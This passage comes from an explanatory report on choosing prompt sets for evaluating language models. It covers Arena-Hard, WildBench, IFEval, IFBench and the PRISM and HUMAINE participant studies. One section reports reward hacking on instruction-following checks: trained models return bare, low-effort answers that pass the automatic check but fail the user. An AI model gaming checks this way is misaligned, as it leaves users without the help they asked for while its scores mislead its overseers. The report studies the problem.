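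GPT-3.5-Turbo scored a separate sample of 75,000 Arena prompts, and only 18% reached the six-point threshold. Because a prompt can lack only one quality, the threshold also favours some kinds of task over others. A request for a short story with an intricate plot may be specific, complex and creative, but if it needs neither problem-solving nor technical accuracy, it can get at most five points and is excluded. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects, and the high share of coding prompts in Arena-Hard supports this.

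Taking two prompts from each topic covers many topics but gives them all equal weight, regardless of how often people ask about them. A topic that thousands of visitors asked about counts no more than one that a few dozen asked about, so the weight of coding in the set depends on how many separate coding topics the grouping produces.

LMArena released version 2.0 of Arena-Hard in spring 2025, according to the file history of its *arena-hard-viewer*. The figures here are for the original 500 prompts. Any quoted Arena-Hard score should include the version.

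### How WildBench selects its tasks

Lin and colleagues started from WildChat and wanted hard tasks that still reflected the mix of requests users make. They removed requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000, conversations of more than five turns, toxic conversations and non-English ones. When two requests had nearly the same embedding (a cosine similarity above 0.9), they kept only one. They also kept only the last conversation from each device, which stops one heavy user from supplying dozens of similar tasks.

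GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then rated the difficulty of each remaining task on a five-point scale. Lin and colleagues dropped a task only if all three models rated it easy or very easy. They sampled 1,500 tasks from the rest, keeping each category's share roughly the same as in WildChat. Human reviewers removed requests that made no sense, which left 1,024 tasks.

Each task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted and people reviewed. One user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with factual data and references to ancient Indian history. Its checklist covers the length, language, data and historical references, so the judge has to consider what the user requested before giving a verdict.

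WildBench offers two ways of scoring. In the cheaper one, GPT-4-Turbo rates each response from 1 to 10. In the other, GPT-4-Turbo compares each response with those of three reference models of different strengths, which reduces the risk of mostly one-sided comparisons. The tested model gets 1 point for a much better response, 0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, -0.5 for a slightly worse one, and -1 for a much worse one. A slight win becomes a tie if the winning response is longer by more than a set number of characters.

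WildBench is designed to preserve WildChat's category shares p_k in the weighted average W, but it measures each w_k on harder tasks than users typically bring. Arena-Hard changes both the shares and the difficulty. A WildBench score is therefore closer than an Arena-Hard score to what WildChat's English-speaking users would experience, though it leaves out their easy requests, on which models may differ less.

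The WildChat team reserved 14,743 conversations for WildBench. Lin and colleagues released the first version of WildBench in March 2024 and the second, with the 1,024 tasks, in May 2024. They planned regular updates because people ask models for new things as the models improve, but both versions are now more than two years old.

### Filtered prompts against random prompts

Li and colleagues also tested whether filtering improves a prompt set. They ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 WildChat prompts, took two prompts from each of the 125 topics with the highest scores, and compared these 250 prompts with 250 random WildChat prompts. GPT-4-Turbo judged the models' responses to both sets. The model ranking from the filtered set had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with the ranking from Arena's voters, compared with 0.455 for the random set.

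Filtering may help because it removes noise. A greeting or a garbled question gives the judge little basis for preferring one answer, so the verdict is close to random. Other results from the same paper support this. Li and colleagues compared pairs of models on Arena prompts and found that the stronger model's lead tended to grow with the prompts' scores. Filtering also helped when Llama-3-70B scored the prompts instead of GPT-4-Turbo, so the benefit does not depend on using the same model to select prompts and judge answers.

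However, noise cannot fully explain why the ranking from the random prompts differed from Arena's. If it did, the confidence intervals on the random set would have been wide, but they were narrow enough to separate 76% of model pairs.

The other explanation is that filtering replaces the users' mix of requests with the designers' idea of a good prompt. On this view, the random set may have ranked the models correctly for WildChat's users, most of whom wanted help with writing, while Arena's ranking reflects the preferences of a different group of users. This can't be checked against a ranking by WildChat's own users, because the dataset contains no votes. Language may also have affected the result. Li and colleagues describe the baseline only as random prompts from WildChat, so it may include Russian and Chinese ones, whereas the Arena ranking was for English.

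In a second experiment, Li and colleagues drew two random sets of 500 prompts from Arena itself. Results on these sets had correlations of 0.647 and 0.725 with Arena's ranking, compared with 0.947 for Arena-Hard. The random sets should have had much the same mix of requests as the votes behind the ranking, so a difference in topics is unlikely to explain their poor match. The random sets, too, separated about three quarters of model pairs.

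The most likely cause is the model judge. On easy questions, the choice often depends on style, and GPT-4-Turbo may judge style differently from the voters. Filtering helps because it removes the prompts on which the model is a poor substitute for people. This is a good reason to filter when a model does the judging, but ordinary prompts can still be useful, since Arena's own ranking comes from people voting on largely unfiltered ones.

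The size of the effect is also uncertain. The two random Arena sets differed by 0.08, and Li and colleagues drew only one random set from WildChat, which was half as large. Another draw could have scored noticeably above or below 0.455, though probably not close to 0.915. All the models in the comparison date from early 2024 or earlier.

A filtered set can rank models correctly and still exaggerate the differences between them. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several Arena topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53% of the time on film recommendations. A company whose customers want film recommendations would have gained almost nothing from the stronger model, but would have expected a large improvement if it had relied on a suite of hard technical prompts.

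Someone building a prompt set from their own records can remove spam, duplicates and unintelligible requests with little risk. Removing easy requests is riskier because it changes what the win rate means. A sensible check is to have people judge responses to a small random sample of ordinary prompts and see whether the model judge agrees with them.

### What real conversations offer and where they mislead

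Real users combine demands in ways that prompt writers rarely think of. One WildBench task asks for the complete file structure of a realistic business simulation that runs in a terminal, with no fixed values because "real life isn't like that". WildBench requests average 979 characters, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard and far fewer in AlpacaEval, and many include earlier turns of the conversation that the model has to take into account. As in everyday work, background reading and conflicting constraints make these tasks harder.

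However, the prompts come from people who chose to use the site. Someone who visits a free research chatbot in 2023 and agrees to have the conversation published is more likely than most to be curious about AI, and less likely to be a nurse asking about a patient or a lawyer with a confidential contract. Adding more conversations from the same site does not correct this bias.

Some visitors also enter prompts whose answers they don't need, such as riddles or jailbreaks, to test the model. This affects Arena and LMSYS-Chat-1M most, because the purpose of the site is to compare models. Researchers who want to study ordinary use also have to discard some of WildChat. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded conversations with adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable prompts, and those that the model refused immediately.

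Privacy rules also remove some ordinary requests. Zheng and colleagues tried to delete conversations that contained personal information, so CVs, letters and emails are probably rarer in LMSYS-Chat-1M than on the site. Zhao and colleagues kept such conversations but removed names, phone numbers and web addresses. A request to summarise a web page then reaches the tested model without the address, and the model can only ask for it or guess. Arena also drops votes on conversations that mention a model or its developer, because a name could reveal which model is which. That rule probably excludes many ordinary questions about writing software with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

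The English-only filters of Arena-Hard and WildBench remove even more. Only 478,498 of WildChat's million conversations are in English, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, so WildBench's language filter alone excludes more than half of the source. Neither suite directly measures how well a model serves people who write in Russian or Chinese, although both groups are well represented in WildChat.

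Finally, prompts from real conversations reflect what people asked the models of their time. WildChat's users were talking to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and Arena-Hard consists of single questions. By 2026, many Arena users were asking models to do whole jobs. Arena counted 160,480 tasks in its agent mode in one recent week, and about a third of recent sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens of input, the length of a long book. Prompts from 2023 and 2024 can still be used to test which model answers a difficult question better, but almost none of them resemble these sessions.

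## Test prompts with requirements that can be checked

Many requests contain requirements that a response either meets or doesn't, such as a word limit or a reply in JSON. A program can check these without a judge. For looser requirements, such as a tone or a persona, researchers write a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, and a language model decides whether the response meets each one. These prompt sets measure how well models follow instructions, but people don't always prefer the response that follows them best.

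### IFEval and one prompt worked through

The best-known set is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They defined 25 types of requirement that a short program can check, including word counts, forbidden words, bullet points and a ban on commas. They added one to three random requirements to each simple request, used a language model to find illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. This produced 541 prompts. One asks for the builder, location and year of the first artificial ice rink in fewer than 487 words, which tests almost nothing because a correct answer needs only about ten.

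This invented example illustrates the check with two of IFEval's constraint types. The prompt requires a description of a rain jacket in at most 20 words, without the word "waterproof". The first line of a model's reply is "Sure, here is a short description:" and the second is "This light jacket keeps you dry in heavy rain, folds into its own pocket and comes in four colours."

IFEval's strict score uses the reply as written. Its loose score uses eight versions of the reply, including ones without the first line, the last line or the symbols for bold and italic text, and counts a constraint as met if any version meets it.

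| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 words | Fail (25 words) | Pass (19 words without the first line) |
| No "waterproof" | Pass | Pass |
| Constraints met | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Whole prompt | Fail | Pass |

The loose score doesn't penalize a polite opening, but it can also pass a reply that really is too long. Zhou and colleagues therefore use it only alongside the strict score. If a shop's website automatically inserts the text into a field with room for 20 words, the strict score is the relevant one.

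### Scoring per prompt and per constraint

A test set can be scored by the share of constraints a model meets or by the share of prompts on which it meets all of them. In Zhou and colleagues' strict results, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints but met all of them on only 76.9% of the prompts.

The score per constraint and the score per prompt can rank models differently. Suppose two models answer ten prompts with two constraints each, and a model passes a prompt only if it meets both. Model A breaks one constraint on six prompts, so it meets 14 of 20 constraints (70%) but passes only four prompts (40%). Model B breaks both constraints on four prompts, so it meets 12 of 20 constraints (60%) and passes six prompts (60%). If one broken constraint makes a response unusable, Model B is the better choice. The score per constraint is more useful for finding out what a model gets wrong.

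Scores per prompt also depend heavily on how many constraints each prompt contains. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 1,245 conversations, each with one to three constraints checked by a program. The average pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, although individual constraints were about as easy to meet in each group. If models failed constraints independently, at most about 6% of three-constraint tasks would have passed (0.40³). The actual rate was about twice that, so failures tend to cluster in the same models and tasks. A pass rate of 50% on a set with three constraints per prompt can therefore be a better result than 60% on a set with one.

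### Overfitting to familiar constraints

By 2025 IFEval could no longer separate the best models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 95.9% for GPT-5 and 95.6% for the runner-up, a difference of about two prompts. It also corrects some IFEval prompts that were flawed or ambiguous.

To test how robust such scores are, Dong and colleagues had a language model write nine close variants of each prompt. Some variants only changed the wording, some added a harmless extra requirement, and some altered the task or constraint, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. A model passed only if it handled all ten versions, and GPT-5's score fell to 78.4%. Some of this drop comes from requiring ten passes, since a model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version would pass all ten only 66% of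 the time. Still, GPT-5 failed at least one version of more than a fifth of the prompts, far more than one would expect from its IFEval score. The stricter test also changed the ranking of models, moving Gemma 3 27B from 17th to 7th among 26 open models.

A larger concern is that developers train models on IFEval's own types of constraint. Nemotron-4 340B's developers, for example, reported generating training data from IFEval's list. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*) to test models on constraints they had not been trained on. They collected ideas from users of language models, wrote other constraints themselves, and kept 58 that a program could check, such as including two statements for every question or writing every Nth word in French. They added these to unreleased WildChat prompts, and people checked that each constraint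 suited its prompt. The set has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each, scored strictly and loosely as in IFEval.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap between scores alone does not prove overfitting, because they also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging. For example, writing every fifth word in French is harder than staying under 487 words, regardless of a model's training.

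Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained versions of Tülu by reinforcement learning, rewarding responses that passed the program's check. They trained every version on 29 new constraint types that appear in neither test, plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types. The version trained on all 25 did best on IFEval, while the number of IFEval types made less difference on IFBench. Models trained on constraints with numbers outside the test's range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, did consistently worse than models trained on the same range.

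However, some of the skill carries over to new constraints. The best-known of these training runs raised Tülu's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. It removed 59% of the failures on IFEval's familiar constraints and 26% of those on IFBench's unfamiliar ones. *VerIF* (2025) also reports that training on five kinds of constraint improved results on most of IFEval's types, including some absent from the training data. A high IFEval score therefore indicates some general ability, but it probably overstates how well a model will handle an unusual request. IFBench's constraints have been public since July 2025, so developers can now train on those too.

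### Conversations, languages and rubrics

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends IFEval from single requests in English to 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. The first turn uses an IFEval prompt. For each later turn, Llama 3.1 405B wrote a request based on a randomly chosen type of constraint, such as a request for a reply entirely in capital letters. Reviewers removed contradictory conversations and rewrote about 15% of the machine translations. The score for each turn is the average of four figures: strict and loose accuracy, each calculated per constraint and per conversation. At each turn, a conversation passes only if the model has followed every instruction so far.

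In tests by He and colleagues, the average score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% on the first turn to 70.7% on the third, and models increasingly broke instructions they had followed earlier. But each turn also adds a constraint, so a lower score could come from forgetting or from having more constraints to satisfy. Xu and colleagues varied conversation length and the number of constraints separately. They found no effect of length between four and ten turns, and models met early constraints as often as recent ones. For newer models, the number of constraints seems to be the main difficulty in conversations of this length.

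Model rankings in Multi-IF depended on the language. On the first turn, o1-preview came seventh of 14 models in English and first in each of the other seven languages. The comparison is imperfect because some instructions, such as those about capital letters, do not apply in every language. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) extended IFEval to French, Japanese and Spanish and also found large differences between languages. An English score is thus a poor guide to how well a model follows instructions in Japanese.

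AdvancedIF covers requirements that a program cannot easily check. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, hired experts to write 1,645 tasks, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria. The same person wrote the task and the first draft of its rubric, so the criteria should match what the writer meant. The set has three parts:

- 402 single requests, each with at least six instructions;
- 736 conversations in which the model must respect earlier instructions;
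- 507 conversations with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product's developer gives the model, for example to suit a voice assistant.

OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5 had the highest average over the three parts, 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7%. The writers kept only prompts on which a model had failed, so these figures do not measure how often the models fail everyday requests.

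ComplexIF provides more recent scores. Its program-checked tasks use constraints from IFBench, and another 1,471 tasks use rubrics based on AdvancedIF, with criteria such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the program-checked tasks but passed only 48.4% of them, and the average was 25.1%. Pass rates on the rubric tasks ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Neither Gemini 4 Carbon nor Claude Fable 5.2 was among the models tested.

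Claude's lead on the rubric tasks warrants some caution because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks and was one of the three judges. Xu and colleagues also kept a task only if at least one of up to eight attempts by the model met every criterion. This filter guarantees that the tasks are solvable, but it also removes tasks that Claude failed but another model might have solved. Gemini had no such advantage on the program-checked tasks, which came from GPT-5.4 and Claude.

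Rubric scores also depend on the judge. Switching between the three judges changed a model's score by 7.1 points on average, although the order of models hardly changed. If one model has a pass rate of 70% from one judge and another has 65% from a different judge, the difference is therefore no evidence that the first model is better.

### Following an instruction and being preferred

A response can pass a check and still be useless. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had three model judges rate from 1 to 10 how well responses to IFBench prompts answered the underlying request. Among the leading models they tested, those with higher constraint scores tended to have lower ratings. On one prompt without a constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation and received 9.3. When the prompt also required exactly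 five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which IFBench counts as a complete success but which received a rating of 2.0.

Some loss of quality is acceptable when a prompt includes a constraint, since nobody can write a good recipe without repeating a word. The judges rated the responses against the request alone, so a low rating can reflect either a hard constraint or a low-effort answer. In the DeepSeek example, though, the response could easily have included an explanation and still met the constraint.

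Training on the checks can make the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained small models this way in five configurations. The average constraint score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0. One prompt asked for definitions of four kinds of musical piece, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, a model defined all four but ignored the format. After training, it used the right format but listed only the names, so most people would probably prefer its earlier answer, even though that answer failed the check.

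The Tülu model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained shows the same conflict between two popular suites. As its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, so a developer's choice between the old and new versions would depend on which suite they relied on. When Pyatkin and colleagues also rewarded answers that a model of human preferences rated highly, the win rate recovered to 31.6%, but the IFEval score was only 86.1%. A leaderboard that reports constraint scores alone, as Yoon and colleagues say the testing company Artificial Analysis does with IFBench, doesn't show this trade-off.

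The preferred answer can also differ from the correct one, as in the mathematics votes that Jung and colleagues studied. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters did not pick the right one in 26% of cases, which may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer. Voters made mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations involving discounts, taxes or square roots, where checking the result takes some effort.

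In these votes, style probably decided more winners than correctness did. Only 23% of the 2,143 cases, about 490, had one right and one wrong answer. Voters more often picked a winner between two right answers, about 800 times. The model minimax-m1 came first in the mathematics votes but fourth in accuracy. Jung and colleagues attribute its popularity to concise answers with a clear structure and derivation.

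The labels came from language models. GPT-5.2 picked out 2,773 mathematical prompts with a definite answer, and then GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked the responses. Jung and colleagues removed the 630 cases on which the two disagreed, probably including many of the harder ones, on which voters may do worse. The two models can also make the same mistake, and a voter who chose the correct answer would then count as wrong. The estimate that voters chose right answers over wrong ones 74% of the time is reasonable for problems that current models can mark easily, but a set with answers known in advance would give a more reliable estimate.

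### When to use checkable prompts in a preference study

Prompts with checkable requirements belong in a preference study if the intended use has firm ones. A shop that needs product descriptions of at most 20 words cannot use a longer one, however well written. It can check the length first and ask a judge to compare two responses only if both pass. If only one passes, it wins, and if neither does, they tie.

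This rule can change the winner. Suppose model A meets the limit on 70% of prompts and model B on 95%, independently of each other. When both pass, people prefer A's text 60% of the time. Both pass on 66.5% of prompts, only A on 3.5%, only B on 28.5% and neither on 1.5%. With a tie worth half a win, A's win rate is

0.60 × 66.5% + 3.5% + 0.5 × 1.5% = 44.2%

A writes better descriptions, but B is the better choice for the shop. If the limit were only a suggestion, the shop could let the judge decide how much a few extra words matter.

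The constraints should come from the intended use. Pyatkin and colleagues admit that some of IFBench's constraints can seem contrived, and few customers would ask for a response with every fifth word in French. IFBench is useful for testing whether a model can follow unfamiliar rules, but adding its prompts to a preference test would give weight to requests that hardly anyone makes. *LIFT* (2026) offers constraints on what a response must include and constraints with a limited scope, which may be closer to ordinary requests.

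Prompts with a known answer or a firm limit can also test the judge. Before a study begins, its organisers can show the judge pairs in which only one response is wrong or breaks a rule. A judge that often picks the faulty response needs a reference answer or a separate program to check the requirement.

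## Test prompts gathered from recruited participants

Visitors to Arena choose to take part, and their votes include almost no information about who they are. Some researchers instead recruit people and pay them to write prompts and judge the responses. With background data on each participant, the researchers can check whether a ranking holds for both young and old people, or for Britons and Americans.

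*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) linked people's ratings of chatbot responses to a detailed survey about each person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset from Meta. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduced HUMAINE, the largest of the three by number of people. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow work at Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants and also supplied PRISM's participants.

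| | PRISM | Community Alignment | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 | 23,404 |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | US, UK |
| Size | 8,011 conversations | 233,319 comparisons | About 24,000 conversations |
| Models compared | 21 | None (one model wrote every response) | 28 |
| Pay per hour | £9 | $28–90 | £9 |
| Prompts | Participants' own | Fixed prompts, then participants' own | Participants' own |

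### Recruitment and instructions

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited samples in the UK and the US that roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and ran smaller studies in 33 other countries. They asked each participant to have six conversations, two about anything, two about "something important to you or that represents your values", and two about something people in their community or country would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a good response.

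Because of these instructions, about two thirds of PRISM's conversations are about values or controversial topics. The guided conversations lean towards subjects such as abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, and the free ones towards recipes, travel and popular culture. The model ranking depends on this mix. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not in free conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Refusals may partly explain this, since they scored about 9 points lower on the 100-point scale than other responses with similar length and formatting. The free conversations alone are a better source of everyday requests than the full dataset.

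HUMAINE let participants choose any topic. They sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, they picked an overall winner or declared a tie, then did the same for four narrower qualities such as communication style. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information and only 2% for technical help, so a HUMAINE ranking is weak evidence about which model programmers would prefer.

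For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told participants to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value. Participants judged responses to fixed prompts before writing their own, and at least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B drafted the fixed prompts and wrote all the responses, so the dataset cannot rank models. The researchers instructed the model to write responses that reflect different values, because ordinary responses, even from different models, tend to express similar ones. The dataset can therefore show how people disagree.

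### How rankings differed between groups

In PRISM, some models ranked very differently among participants from one region than they did overall. PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Kirk and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these shifts, and the seven-place moves could be largely chance. When they drew 100 participants at random, the ranking of the top ten models was very unstable, because 100 people provide only about 14 comparisons for each pair of models. Most regional groups cannot be much larger than 100, since the regions outside the UK and the US share at most about 900 participants.

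HUMAINE has far more participants per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Older people declared more ties (12.5%, compared with 9.7% in the youngest group).

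Because each participant belongs to an age group, an ethnic group and a political group at once, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model. For a given participant, model i's advantage over model j is

η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (u_i − u_j) / √3

Here θ is a model's general strength, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances of a win and a tie are

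P(i wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

where a larger ν means more ties. The fit estimates all the adjustments together, so it doesn't credit age with a preference that really follows political views.

Petrova and colleagues report the average shifts without intervals, and many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so some of the movement must be noise. The age effect is still probably real. Age has fewer and generally larger groups than ethnicity or politics, so chance alone should have moved the age rankings less, but they moved more. This comparison is inexact because the fit shrinks poorly supported adjustments towards zero. Some ethnic groups are small even in later data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a HUMAINE release with 174,000 votes on 33 models. For the 15 models it analyses, the largest ethnic group supplied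 14,266 votes and another only 1,392.

### Who asks and who judges

A model can rank differently among older people because they ask about other topics or because they judge the same answers differently. The formula for η has no term for the topic, so HUMAINE's age adjustments combine both effects. To see how either one can produce the same result, suppose people ask only about technology and health, and compare models A and B.

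| | Share of questions on technology | A's win rate on technology | A's win rate on health | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Older people who ask differently | 20% | 70% | 40% | 46% |
| Older people who judge differently | 50% | 60% | 32% | 46% |

A wins among younger people and loses among older people whether the two groups ask different questions or judge answers differently. If only the questions differ, a company with a health website can choose B without considering its customers' ages. If the judgements differ, the size of B's lead on that website depends on the customers' ages, and age could decide the winner on other subjects.

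With topic labels, an analyst can split the gap between two groups. Let p_1k and p_2k be the shares of their prompts in category k, and w_1k and w_2k the model's win rates there. The gap W_1 − W_2 is the sum of two parts:

asking = sum of (p_1k − p_2k) × (w_1k + w_2k) / 2

judging = sum of (w_1k − w_2k) × (p_1k + p_2k) / 2

In the example, the 9-point gap comes entirely from what people ask in one case and entirely from how they judge responses in the other. Real categories are cruder, so if older people ask harder health questions than younger people, the formula wrongly attributes the effect to how they judge. Having everyone judge the same prompts and responses is the only way to rule this out.

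Different groups of people ask about different things. In PRISM, older participants talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. Kirk and colleagues tested many such links between topics and groups, and 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

In 40 cases in PRISM, two or more participants happened to type the same prompt and receive exactly the same response, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. When one model answered "Does God exist?" with "yes", three people gave it 71, 17 and 17. In 44 other cases, the same participant rated identical responses, and the scores differed by only 6 points.

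This comparison exaggerates the disagreement between people. The repeated responses usually appeared on the same screen, which made it easy to score them the same, so the 6 points understate how much a person's ratings vary from day to day. Some people may also score more generously than others, even if they prefer the same models. Eight participants gave the greeting "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores from 21 to 100, which is unlikely to reflect a difference in values.

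A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem of sliders by having people choose between responses. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of Community Alignment's five countries, matched to the national population on traits including age, gender and education. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four fixed responses to each. One was Llama's default response, and the other three expressed contrasting or balanced values, for example traditional and secular ones. Among people who picked one of those three, values varied widely within each country, but the spread was similar in all five.

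The share of choices that went to the default response varied by country, from 61% in the US to 35% in India. Everyone chose among the same responses, so different questions cannot explain the gap. Differences in taste could explain it, but so could translation, since many participants read translated responses. Careless answers would also lower a country's share, because random clicking would select the default 25% of the time.

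Whether a study can separate asking from judging depends on who judges which prompts:

| Design | What a difference between groups can come from |
|---|---|
| Each group judges responses to its own prompts (PRISM, HUMAINE) | Asking, judging or both |
| All groups judge the same responses (Community Alignment's fixed prompts, the YouGov survey) | Judging |
| One panel judges responses to every group's prompts | Asking |
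| Every group judges responses to every group's prompts | Both, measured separately |

The last design is the most informative and needs the most judgements. Its weakness is that people judging responses to someone else's prompt may not know what the writer wanted, and Zhang and colleagues warn that these judges may apply different criteria than they would for their own prompts. A study can measure this by having some participants also judge responses to their own prompts.

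### Rankings for individual users

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compares individual users' rankings of models with the overall ranking. It uses the Arena conversations released in 2023, which came from visitors rather than recruited participants, and ranks the models separately for each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes. The average Spearman correlation between the personal and overall rankings was 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.48) with Elo ratings and 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.10) with Bradley-Terry strengths. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall leaderboard is misleading for choosing a model.

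The data do not support such a strong conclusion, because each user cast few votes. The average user wrote 59 prompts, which gives each of 20 models about six contests. A win rate measured over six contests has an error of about 20 percentage points. If all users had identical preferences and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation between a personal and an overall ranking would therefore be only about 0.6 (15 / √(15² + 20²)), or about 0.4 for a user with 25 votes. The confidence intervals don't address this problem, because they account for the choice of users but not for the noise in each user's ranking.

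The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 also suggests noise. Both figures come from the same votes, so if users' preferences were unrelated to the overall ranking, the Elo figure should be near zero too. A Bradley-Terry fit can be very inaccurate with so little data, because a model that has won all of its two or three contests has no finite best estimate. Elo ratings are less prone to this problem because they move in small steps from a common starting point.

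Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' personal ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. For Elo, the error was 35% lower than when predicting the average ratings for everyone. However, they tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose the prediction model's design by its results on those same users, so the improvement is probably smaller for new users.

A better test would split each user's votes into random halves and rank the models on each half. If personal preferences matter, a user's two rankings should agree more closely with each other than with rankings based on the same number of votes from other people. The test still would not show whether users' rankings differ because they write different prompts or because they judge responses differently. That distinction doesn't matter to someone choosing a model for personal use, because they will use it with their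 own prompts.

### Strengths, costs and limits

Recruited participants know they are taking part in research, and those in PRISM gave informed consent to the release of their conversations. Other researchers can use their survey answers to analyse groups that the original researchers did not consider. When a sample's characteristics are known, researchers can also reweight it to match a population, as Petrova and colleagues did with census data. But a sample that matches the census represents adults in general, who may differ considerably from a particular product's customers.

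Paid participants who match a population on a few traits can still differ from it in others. Everyone in PRISM and HUMAINE had signed up with Prolific and was used to working online. Zhang and colleagues tried to recruit a balanced group but had trouble doing so. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, 69% of the Indian participants were men, and even those who judged responses in Hindi needed some English to read the instructions. The researchers later recruited more people from under-represented groups and published balanced subsets, but the subsets do not match the population on education.

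Participants also have to think of something to ask, whether or not they need an answer. One cluster of PRISM prompts consists of 60 versions of "Hello". HUMAINE used a language model to warn people who made too little effort, and removed fewer than 1.6% of them.

At £9 an hour, paying participants cost about £16,000 for PRISM's 70-minute task and about £54,000 for HUMAINE's 15-minute task, before platform fees and staff time. Adding a new model requires more participants, so results quickly become outdated. PRISM's ratings are for 2023 models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. HUMAINE's leaderboard adds new models, but the published differences between age groups are for Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models from that time.

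The prompts stay useful for longer than the ratings. A team can run PRISM's opening prompts on current models, but it would need new ratings for the responses. A model judge could supply those ratings cheaply, but the ratings would no longer show what people in different groups prefer. Developers may also have trained on the prompts, since Kirk and colleagues published the dataset partly for training.

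## Comparing a prompt set with the use the conclusion is about

A preference test supports a conclusion about other people's requests only if its prompts resemble those requests. Checking this means writing down whose requests the conclusion is about, finding out what those people ask for, and labelling their requests and the test prompts in the same way to compare them.

### Stating the claim

The claim that people prefer model A to model B is about chatbot users in general, so the prompts should roughly match the mix of requests the public makes. Evidence on the general public is of little use for deciding whether A is better for a bank's help page, because that depends on the bank's customers. A bank that already runs a chatbot can estimate its customers' mix of requests by labeling a random sample of its records. With a sample of 1,000 requests, a category that makes up 10% of all requests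 will come out between about 8% and 12% in 19 samples out of 20. A bank without records has to guess, and should try several plausible mixes.

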